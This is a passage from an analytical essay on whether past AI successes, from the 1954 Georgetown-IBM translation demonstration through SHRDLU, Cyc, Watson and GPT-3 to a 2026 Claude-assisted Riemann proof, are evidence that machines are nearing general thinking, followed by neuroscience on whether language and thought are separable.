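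Ngo noticed that the paradox "also cuts the other way". If chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon replied in 2022 that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended.

On mathematics, events have favoured Ngo. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Claude, the company's language model. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that specialists certified the proof the next day using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is about 17 million lines long. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026), Alpöge chose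 which avenues to explore over about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he does not yet understand all of them.

Benzon was right that mathematics is open-ended, but machines made progress in it anyway. It doesn't follow that they will do the same in physics or law. Narayanan had suggested that machines reason best where they can get quick and accurate feedback, and that they lack it in law because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments. A program like Lean can grade proofs. If that is why machines succeeded in mathematics, then even a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years is weaker evidence than one might expect that machines are close to general thinking.

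### The obstacles that remain

Even an impressive success at one task may leave other problems unsolved. Sceptics often list these problems, and one such list has six: making plans that contain smaller plans, continuing to learn after training has ended, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with situations unlike the training data, and being reliable. These sceptics think that progress on text does little to solve these problems, and that machines won't be capable of general thinking until researchers have solved them all.

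Suppose five problems remain and researchers have a 0.8 chance of solving each within twenty years. If the problems are independent, so that solving one makes solving the others no more likely, the chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Someone who is confident about each problem should therefore still expect at least one to remain unsolved. But if the problems are so closely linked that one advance would solve all five, and none would be solved without it, the chance is 0.8. If they form two independent groups, with the problems in each group linked in this way, it is 0.64.

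The items on the sceptics' list are probably partly linked. A system that copes well with unfamiliar situations needs fewer examples, and many failures of reliability come from unfamiliar situations. The length of the list is also partly arbitrary. A sceptic could lower the answer to 0.11 by dividing the same difficulties into ten items and keeping 0.8 for each, without discovering any new obstacle. On the other hand, a list contains only the obstacles somebody has thought of, and Dreyfus's climber was supposed to worry about the ones he had not noticed.

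How far a success with language should raise the odds also depends on how closely the remaining problems are linked to it. If they have nothing to do with language, Stuart Dreyfus's monkey is a fair comparison. But when an online post, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, drew a similar comparison with climbing Everest, one reader replied that insisting on tackling the real problem directly can be a mistake. Sometimes it is right to work on neighbouring problems until the important parts of the real one become visible, even though some of that work will turn out to be pointless.

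### Extending a curve

Optimists may answer that they need no list of obstacles, because they can plot past progress and extend the curve. The usual objection is that growth never continues for ever. An exponential curve keeps multiplying by the same factor, while a levelling curve, also called a sigmoid because of its S shape, starts in the same way and then flattens out. The trouble is that the two are almost identical at first:

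| t | Levelling curve, 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) | Exponential curve, e<sup>t</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| −4 | 0.0180 | 0.0183 |
| −3 | 0.0474 | 0.0498 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20.09 |

At t = −3 the curves are only about 5 per cent apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By t = 3 one is more than twenty times as high as the other. Someone with only the first three measurements cannot tell which curve they are on. If the curve does level off, they cannot tell where, since one with a ceiling of 100 would fit those measurements about as well as this one, whose ceiling is 1. This is as much a problem for sceptics as for optimists, because progress might level off only after machines had passed the point in dispute.

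In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains about people who are sure that AI progress is about to level off. He agrees that it must eventually, as the airspeed record did when it stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour after rising through several generations of engine. But he argues that forecasters often expect the flattening too soon. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise, and energy forecasters that the growth of solar power would slow down. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and the next model released did better than the team had predicted. But Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

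He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand what drives it. For people who lack that understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version that matches his figures, a trend that has lasted s years has a t/(s + t) chance of ending within the next t years. If AI's present run of progress began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

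That figure depends heavily on the starting date. If the present run began in 2024, when models started working through problems step by step before answering, the same formula gives a 50 per cent chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's Law is a reasonable way to counter the feeling that a trend must be nearly over, but it is a poor substitute for specific reasons, such as the shortage of human-written text that Bergstrom and West point to.

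### The opposite mistake

The first-step inference can be weak, but that does not show that thinking machines are a long way off, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. Suppose a machine's success turns out to be worthless as evidence because the machine had seen all the answers. Someone who put the probability of H at 0.10 before the success should then go back to 0.10, not down to zero.

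People often make this mistake when they argue that language models lack some essential ingredient, though they may be right that one is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in 2026, reports that making models bigger still improves them, and that there is little hard evidence this will soon stop. Yet prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, think that bigger models will not be enough. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus cites a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bet that researchers would find another design as big an improvement as the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Marcus treats this as a retreat, but Altman could expect a better design without believing that general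 thinking requires one.

Even if machine thought does require a new discovery, we can't predict when it will arrive without estimating how long that discovery will take. Alexander attempts this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The transformer is nine years old, so he uses Lindy's Law to put the chance of an equally important invention at 50 per cent within nine years and 25 per cent within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he puts the chance at 25 per cent within about five years. He adds that AI companies already have enormous computing power and could apply a new method quickly.

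This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a missing ingredient must put general thinking decades away. But the chance of general thinking is lower than the 25 per cent chance of a big invention, because the invention may not be the right one. If there is an even chance that it would be enough, the figure falls to 12.5 per cent. Alexander also claims that companies would find a replacement within months if bigger models stopped improving, but this is a guess, since nobody has yet had to do that research.

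AI as Normal Technology points out that Moravec's paradox can mislead people in the same way. Some researchers say that robots are no immediate threat to jobs because robotics is hard for machines. They used to say the same of computer vision, until deep learning suddenly improved it in 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

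One way to avoid the mistake is to make a forecast and defend it separately. In the discussion of Mitchell's paper, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he couldn't tell whether she and Marcus expected faster or slower progress than people who had published numbers. Carl Shulman answered that she occasionally mentioned a century or more, though two years later he thought she was backing away from that. A forecast of a century, like a forecast of ten years, needs evidence about what remains to be done and how quickly researchers are doing it.

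## Language programs once taken as first steps, 1954 to 2020

We can look for such evidence in programs that people have already taken for first steps. Five well-known ones dealt with language or with the knowledge needed to understand it. What each program achieved matters less than whether anybody got further by the same method.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front pages the next day. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that most people had never before heard of a computer being used for anything but numbers.

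Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, wanted a small working experiment instead of more theory. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each entry gave one or two English equivalents, along with code numbers that triggered the rules. The Russian preposition "o" can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the computer look back for code 241 or 242. The computer printed "about" if it found 241 and "of" if it found 242. "Nauka" (science) carried 242, so "nauka o" became "science of". Another pair of codes reversed two words, so the Russian phrase that literally reads "general major" came out as "major general".

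The demonstration covered just over sixty sentences, mostly about organic chemistry and built on a few patterns, such as "starch is produced from potatoes". Dostert and his linguist, Paul Garvin, carefully chose sentences with no questions or negatives, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the", so a translator has to work out where English needs it, and Garvin mostly avoided sentences that raised this problem. The rules used only neighbouring words as context. Hutchins reconstructed how the program worked and concluded that it was not a fraud. With a bigger dictionary, it could have translated many more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But it could translate the sentences on politics and law, which the newspapers liked best, only because Garvin had written codes specifically for them.

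Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He guessed that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He was more careful about what he had already achieved. He called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he wrongly assumed that the remaining work would be the same kind of work he had already done.

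The demonstration did attract money. The CIA paid for a full-scale project at Georgetown, giving about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

### The box in the pen

In a 1960 paper, Bar-Hillel explained why adding words and rules would not be enough. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing pen or a playpen. Any reader knows at once that the box was in the playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and the story doesn't mention it. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right meaning, except by some arbitrary trick that would fail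 on the next example.

Bar-Hillel was arguing against the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field. Weaver thought a computer could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they already know things about the world. When colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge too, he said it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", partly because people know more facts than anyone could list. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, or ten, or eleven, without having stored any of this. A machine would have to work out such facts when it needed them, and nobody had a serious proposal for how it could.

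Bar-Hillel also thought that partial success misled people about how much work was left. He estimated that in a typical twenty-word sentence from a Russian scientific article, the best methods of the day still left five or six words with several possible translations. Because the methods had ruled out nearly all of the thousands of possible combinations, researchers felt they had almost finished. Bar-Hillel compared this to what others had called the "80% fallacy", and said that the last 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first 80. He later made much the same complaint about AI in general.

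Six years later, a committee advising the American government came to a similar conclusion. ALPAC (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, found that there had been no unaided machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology, and one of them, essentially the Georgetown system, translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension.

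The committee pointed out that the sentences of 1954 were more readable than these. The later programs had to translate an article that their makers had not written rules around, so the difference does not mean that the programs had got worse. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging" for this reason. It did not claim that machine translation was impossible, and it wanted the research to continue as science. But Nelson (1967) reported in Science that by the following year only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

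Machine translation eventually became useful through other methods. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM built programs that learned from large collections of human translations, and in the 2010s neural networks replaced these programs. Those who expected computers to translate were right, but Dostert's method contributed very little to the success.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It had the knowledge that Bar-Hillel said a computer lacked, but only about a few toys. It simulated a robot arm and a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user typed requests in English, and the program carried them out on a screen, answered questions about them and explained why it had taken each action.

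SHRDLU analysed grammar, worked out meanings and reasoned about the table, and it could use any one of these to help with the others. The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid already on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block in the box. SHRDLU could choose between these meanings by checking whether there was a blue pyramid on a block. A reader interprets the box in the pen in the same way, by using knowledge of the situation as well as the words.

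SHRDLU impressed people who were sceptical about AI. Mitchell describes the British government's commissioned review of the field, the 1973 Lighthill report, as extremely negative about AI's prospects, but Lighthill considered SHRDLU one of the few hopeful signs. In a 1978 passage that Taylor & Francis reproduce, Dennett credited Winograd with "ingenious and plausible partial solutions" to the problem of building a system that takes instructions, plans, and keeps track of what it has changed.

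The solutions stayed partial because they depended on the table. SHRDLU had a complete list of the objects on it and every property they could have, so it could answer a question by searching the list. If it found no blue pyramid, there was none. Nobody can write such a list for a kitchen, let alone for everything people talk about. "Pick up" had one clear meaning when the only things to pick up were blocks. But people also pick up languages, colds, children from school and the bill for dinner, and a programmer would have to define each meaning and write down what the program needed to know to tell them apart. Each addition could also interfere with earlier ones.

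In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd says he chose blocks because he wanted something concrete. A colleague at Harvard was using airline reservations, which Winograd found boring. Minsky had suggested children's stories, which he thought would be simpler than stories for adults. Winograd doubted this, and he was probably right, since the methods of the time had failed even on a story about a boy and his toy box.

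Winograd soon gave up on SHRDLU and later left AI altogether, partly under the influence of Dreyfus. In *Thinking Machines* (Winograd, 1991), he found "a larger grain of truth in the criticisms than in the enthusiastic predictions". He did not think thinking machines were impossible. He told Vendelø in 2000 that the brain is a mechanical system, but that AI still lacked the basic science it needed. He expected that science to come from biology. He also expected computers to master more and more tasks through statistics and processing power, without "thinking like a person". He was right about the statistics and processing power, but he pictured separate applications, such as dictation and image recognition, and did not suggest that one program might do many such tasks.

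### Common sense entered by hand

SHRDLU's trouble might simply have been that it had too few facts. The commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s suggested the same thing. They applied rules taken from specialists, and Mitchell explains that they often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense, which they had not thought to write down.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a logical language. Its staff entered statements such as that a parent is older than his or her child, or that nobody can be in two places at once, and a program drew conclusions from them. Because many of the statements are true only in some settings (vampires fear garlic, but only in stories), the staff sorted them into contexts. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

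Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, and it was a better idea than he had allowed. It could deduce the infinitely many facts about chairs from a few general statements, so it did not need a separate entry for each one. But the work had no obvious end. In the mid-1980s Lenat estimated that it would take 350 person-years. By the late 2010s the staff had put in well over a thousand and entered more than twenty million facts and rules. The company that grew out of the project sold the system to businesses and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to teach itself from ordinary text.

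Cyc never had the kind of sudden success that persuades people that machines will soon think, but it is a useful test of what SHRDLU lacked. If SHRDLU had lacked only a large stock of explicit facts, supplying them in Cyc should have produced a program that could hold an ordinary conversation, but decades of work did not.

### Watson after the quiz show

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful human champions at Jeopardy!, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Watson collected possible answers by searching a large store of text, including encyclopedias and news articles; its designers did not try to write down common sense. More than a hundred procedures then scored each answer, for example by checking whether it was the right sort of thing or whether the dates fitted. The system had learned from thousands of old clues how much weight to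 give each score, and it pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in an answer was high enough.

Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities," a mistake no human champion would have made. Watson made it because it treated the category as one weak piece of evidence among many.

IBM moved Watson quickly from the quiz to medicine. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive who claimed that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds", and IBM said on its website that Watson understood "context and nuance in seven languages". The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before putting it into regular use. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson for Oncology, a product that advised on cancer treatment. IBM sold most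 of its health business in 2022.

Several products shared the Watson name, so their failures do not all reflect on the program that won the quiz. But the quiz had suited Watson's method unusually well. Nearly every clue had a short answer that was already in print, and years of old programmes supplied clues with correct answers. Watson had become very good at finding such answers, but that is only a small part of treating cancer. A patient's notes may be incomplete or contradictory, the best treatment may not be in any book, and doctors may disagree about it afterwards.

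### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

In all four of these systems, people had to do more work for each new subject. They wrote codes for words, definitions for verbs, facts for the encyclopedia or scoring procedures for the quiz. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, did not need such work for each new subject.

The model had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths and learned from a huge collection of web pages and books by predicting the next piece of text. Predicting the next line of a recipe takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a legal judgment or a column of sums, so a network that gets better at all of them has to learn something useful about each.

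Few-shot prompting, the technique that had impressed Ngo, gave the model worked examples of a task and relied on what the network had already learned. A user might type three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. The model would produce another French word, because that was the most likely continuation of the list. If the user instead typed a few sums with their answers, the same model would attempt the next sum. Only the prompt changed between the two tasks, and anyone who could type could give the model a new task in a minute.

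GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. Sums also appear in ordinary text, so OpenAI searched the model's training text for the test problems. It found fewer than 1 in 100 of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But the model got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. A child who has learned to carry can add four-digit numbers almost as well as three-digit ones, so GPT-3 evidently had not learned the method taught in schools, or could not apply it reliably.

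Some people called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Altman, whose company had built it, said publicly that the hype was excessive and that the model still made silly mistakes. Both views were reasonable. GPT-3 was unreliable at almost everything, but it differed in kind from the earlier four programs. Its range grew without anyone planning for each new task, and bigger versions of the same network were better at many tasks at once. Progress in the earlier cases had stopped in large part because each new subject took so much work to add, so a sceptic needed a different reason to expect progress with GPT-3's method to stop.

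OpenAI trained later versions of GPT-3 on people's judgements of which answers were better, and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, which could follow instructions without worked examples. GPT-4, released in 2023, was much more reliable and could also take images as input. From 2024, developers rewarded models for reaching correct answers to problems that a computer could check, and the models learned to work through long chains of steps before answering. Developers also let them run programs, search the web and work on a task for hours. These systems still start from a network trained to predict text, so GPT-3 was an early stage in their development. But each later addition supplied something GPT-3 lacked, and it is hard to say how far text prediction would have got without them.

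### The critics' record

Critics have also made claims about what machines can and cannot do, and it is only fair to check those in the same way.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that the methods of 1960 could not provide it. His doubts about the near future held up for decades. But Bar-Hillel (1962) also wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific material, would "never approach that of qualified human translators". That prediction has not held. Language models now translate a good deal of routine technical prose between widely used languages about as well as a competent professional, though they do worse in languages with little text to learn from. They also easily handle the box in the pen, which he could not imagine a program doing. Weaver was partly right as well, because a language model does rely heavily on the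 surrounding words. It can use them well because it has already learned from an enormous number of other sentences, many of them about toys and pens.

Bar-Hillel's view of literary translation has lasted better. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he said the translator of a novel must have imagination, creative ability and a knowledge of the author's background, and should preferably have lived among speakers of the language. Models can now produce a readable draft translation of a novel, but people still dispute whether they can produce a good one.

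Bar-Hillel could be too optimistic himself. A section heading in his 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, described high-quality commercial translation by machines and people together as "attainable in the near future". Two years later the Georgetown project tried that combination and found it slower and more expensive than human translators alone. Correcting machine output is now an ordinary part of a translator's job, so Bar-Hillel, like many enthusiasts, was right about the arrangement but expected it too soon.

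Mitchell's paper of mid-2021 is harder to judge, because she was mostly describing the present. She borrowed Marcus's example of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, and wrote that these abilities were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". That was a fair description of AI in 2021. She also listed conversation among the things that had proved hardest for machines, but about a year and a half later ChatGPT was holding conversations with millions of people. Acting out a film title still requires a body, but a model can now easily guess one from a written description of someone's gestures.

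Mitchell made no false forecast here, because she had not said how long the gap would last and left open whether bigger networks and more data might close it. But anyone who took "far beyond" to mean "a long way off" would have been badly wrong about conversation. A large gap in ability can close quickly, so its size is a poor guide to how long that will take.

Bergstrom and West's 2025 list parodies optimists who admit that language models can't do mathematics, can't write good scientific papers, often make things up and haven't reached general intelligence, but promise that all this will change. The optimists were right to expect rapid improvement in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Success at set problems is much weaker evidence about scientific papers,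 since a good paper also needs a question worth asking and often an experiment. Models still make things up, though less often on simple questions. Bergstrom and West were right to doubt that general intelligence would arrive in the "another six months" that the optimists in their parody wanted.

Their strongest example of unreliability is a Google search from January 2025. They asked how much someone paid $50 an hour earns in a year. One multiplication gives about $104,000 for a full-time job, but Google's AI summary gave an average of $67,254, apparently copied from a jobs website. They were right to warn people about the error, though one failed search is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

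Bergstrom and West also predicted more generally that a model built for any specific task will probably do better at it than a general one. They pointed out that training one model on many languages tends to weaken it in each, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. Translation is a natural test of the prediction, and the results have gone against it. At the field's main annual competition in 2024, a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the top-ranked systems for most of the language pairs. Specialised models may still be cheaper, and may still do better on other tasks.

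These critics were generally better at explaining the problems with a particular method than at predicting what machines in general could not do. Bar-Hillel's "never" and Dostert's "five, perhaps three, years" have the same weakness, because each man judged the future of translation by the only methods he knew.

### How much five cases can tell us

The five cases can be treated as a track record for estimating the odds that the next first step will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, someone who knew in 2020 only that the previous four methods had stalled would have given GPT-3's method a 1/6 chance of going much further.

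But the four failures were not independent. In the translation program, SHRDLU and Cyc, people wrote the rules or facts by hand, and all three were hard to extend because writing more took so much work. Watson learned some things from examples, but people still designed its procedures around a quiz. If all four failed for one shared reason, they are closer to one failure than to four, and the formula then gives 1/3. Neither figure deserves much trust, because they differ by a factor of two depending on how we count the failures, and the history doesn't show which count is correct.

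The choice of cases is also biased, because people pick them after they know how things turned out. SHRDLU is famous partly because it makes a good story about disappointed hopes. Dictation software rarely appears in such lists, though it would support the opposite conclusion. Winograd told Vendelø that when he was a student, people argued heatedly over whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech, since so many phrases sound alike. By 2000, programs with no such understanding were reaching accuracies of up to 90 per cent, and the same statistical approach kept improving. A list of five such cases would make early success look like an excellent predictor of later success.

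Knowing the outcome also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. The online post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* tries to reconstruct how SHRDLU looked to AI researchers at the time, and argues that they could not easily have seen that they were going wrong. A program that discussed its own actions in English was remarkable in 1970, and its limits became clear only when people tried to extend it.

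Finally, none of the five histories includes a machine that everyone agrees has reached general thinking. They can show that a method went further than its predecessors, as GPT-3's did, but without such a machine for comparison, they can't show how far it still has to go.

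## Whether fluent language is a sign of thought

Language models write so fluently that many people feel the models must think. In humans, fluent language is usually a good sign of thought, and Turing based his test on that link. But neuroscientists have studied people who can reason with very little language, and others who speak well but reason badly. Some critics cite these studies as evidence that a machine could master language without getting any closer to general thinking.

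### Reasoning without language

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) conclude that adults do not need language for any kind of thought tested so far. Part of their evidence comes from functional MRI, a scanning method that shows which parts of the brain become more active during a task. Experimenters scan volunteers as they read or listen to sentences, and then to something similar but meaningless, such as lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are the language network, which lies mostly in the left half of the brain. The experimenters then check whether these areas also respond when the volunteers do sums or solve puzzles.

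Language and other kinds of thinking mostly use different areas of the human brain. The language network responds to speech, writing and sign language, but hardly at all to arithmetic, formal logic, computer code or working out what someone else believes. Logic, arithmetic and code engage other areas, called the multiple demand network because they are active in many kinds of difficult task.

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova and colleagues found that the language areas of healthy volunteers responded to pictures of events, though less than to sentences about them. Yet people whose language areas were badly damaged understood the pictures as well as other people did.

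The stronger evidence therefore comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties with severe damage to the left side of the brain. The men heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, when guessing would give about 50. But each got 19 out of 20 subtractions right.

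The men could also use structure in arithmetic that they could not use in sentences. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, much as swapping the man and the lion changes who dies. On 40 subtractions that tested this, the three men scored 40, 35 and 37. They also knew what brackets do. Working through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gives 24 instead of 6, but on 64 problems of this kind the men made that mistake only four times, once and twice, respectively. Each got between 43 and 52 answers right.

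These men had lost most of their grammar, but each could still match about 60 out of 66 spoken words to the right picture. They had learned arithmetic before they fell ill, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children to learn it. The study therefore shows that an adult can calculate without working grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies of other patients who could plan, do algebra or reason about causes, but many of these studies describe only one or a few people.

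Thinking can also fail while language survives. Some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but seem to have full command of language, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have an intellectual disability yet speak almost typically. Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when each of two abilities can fail without the other. This is better evidence of separate systems than a loss in only one direction, because a patient who has lost only language might just have lost the more fragile of two abilities that share one system.

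### Whether language helps people think

Results from larger groups of patients are less clear-cut. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients who did not. Both groups had to put pictures in order to tell a story, without having to speak. The patients with aphasia scored 35 per cent on average and the others 61 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at matching photographs of faces.

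A second group of 81 stroke patients, 46 of whom had aphasia, sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. They had to work out the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". The patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of six possible sorts, compared with 4.4 for the others. Patients who understood speech less well tended to do worse. The correlation was 0.46, which means that differences in comprehension were associated with about a fifth of the variation in scores that age, education and similar factors did not explain.

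Fedorenko and colleagues reply that such results are to be expected, because areas for language and reasoning lie close together and one stroke can damage both. Baldo and colleagues checked that the size of the damage did not explain their results, but two injuries of the same size can affect different areas. They also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who had no known brain injury. She was born deaf and had no language until she got hearing aids at 32. She later learned many words but very little grammar. On one reasoning test she solved every item that involved completing a visual pattern, but only 20 per cent of those that involved working out a relation between shapes.

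Chelsea also had no schooling. Baldo and colleagues doubt that this explains her results, because she did well at jigsaws and copying patterns with blocks. But school may help more with abstract relations than with jigsaws, and someone without language misses much of what other people learn by being told. One person's scores cannot separate these causes.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A single adult who calculates well with almost no grammar shows that calculation doesn't require grammar, even if other patients calculate badly, but doesn't show that language never helps. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have serious trouble with numbers, so Varley's three men may be unusual. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy adults reasoned worse while repeating irrelevant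 words or syllables, whereas tapping a rhythm did much less harm. People probably talk themselves through some problems, even if they could solve others without doing so.

Some researchers give language a much larger role. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, not from brain scans, which might not settle the matter anyway. *Seeing inferences* reports that people who made simple deductions by watching scenes used a brain network closely resembling the one for verbal reasoning. The study's interpretation is that words and pictures both lead to the same underlying logical form, though the result might also suggest that people were silently putting the scenes into words.

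### Formal and functional competence

Fedorenko also helped apply these findings to machines. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish two abilities that people usually have together. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, including what its words mean and how they combine. Functional competence is using the language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a sense of what other people are thinking and the ability to keep track of a situation.

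For example, formal competence is enough to know that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" needs "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is "cabinet". It is also enough to recognize "Arthur doesn't own a dog" and "The dog is brown" as English sentences. But it takes functional competence to notice that the second makes no sense right after the first. Language models of the time sometimes wrote such pairs.

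Mahowald and colleagues think it is a fallacy to assume that anything good at language must be good at thought. They give an example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When asked to continue "The meaning of life is", it produced text that included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but means almost nothing. Machines can evidently learn grammar without learning to think, and they may not need enormous amounts of text to do it. A model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people.

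By Bayes' rule, fluency is weak evidence of thought because a machine could easily have become fluent without thinking. But when a model answers a hard question correctly, the correctness of the answer may be much stronger evidence than its grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues found that models had nearly matched people at formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was uneven. GPT-4 did well at arithmetic with small numbers and badly with large ones. The researchers thought learning to predict words was probably not enough for functional competence, and expected successful models to need separate parts for language and reasoning. Designers might build these parts in, or the parts might develop during training.

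The gap has narrowed much since then. The models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a calculator or any other outside program. This is evidence against the idea that designers must attach a separate reasoning system, though specialised parts may still develop inside the network. But Mahowald and colleagues were right that training on prediction would need to be supplemented, since developers also rewarded these models for solving problems. As *Large Language Models* (2023) says, the distinction between the two competences is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

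### From brains to machines

Some critics draw a much stronger conclusion from the brain research than Mahowald and colleagues do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. In the human brain, one network handles language and others handle reasoning.
2. A language model has learned to do what the language network does.
3. Therefore its success is no step toward thinking.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model may have learned other things as well. The first line describes how an adult brain divides its work. It doesn't show what a learner could pick up from text, which people use their whole brains to write. A court judgment records reasoning, a novel records what its characters believe about one another, and a repair manual records how somebody diagnosed an engine fault. A network that learns to predict all of these could learn from the results of thought as well as from the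 grammar. Mahowald and colleagues accept this and write that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire "much of functional linguistic competence".

The scans even provide an argument against the critics. When people read computer code or do mathematics, they rely mainly on areas outside the language network. By this measure, code and equations are not language. Developers train language models on huge quantities of both, so the name "language model" understates the range of the training material.

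People rarely write down what everybody knows, and a published proof usually omits the failed attempts. A model trained on text might therefore learn what good conclusions look like without learning how to reach them. We cannot tell from the brain research whether this has happened, because nobody in those studies learned to think from text.

Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the best-known version of the strong claim in a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", even if trained until the heat death of the universe. Their reason was that much of what people know is never put into words. LeCun still holds this view, and after leaving Meta he set out to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data.

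Mitchell defends a similar view in *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She writes that people are curious, try things out, have bodies, and care about what happens, rather than passively predicting the next word. Dreyfus had made much the same point about bodies and needs. These are real differences between how people and models learn, but each matters to general thinking only if a machine cannot get the same ability another way.

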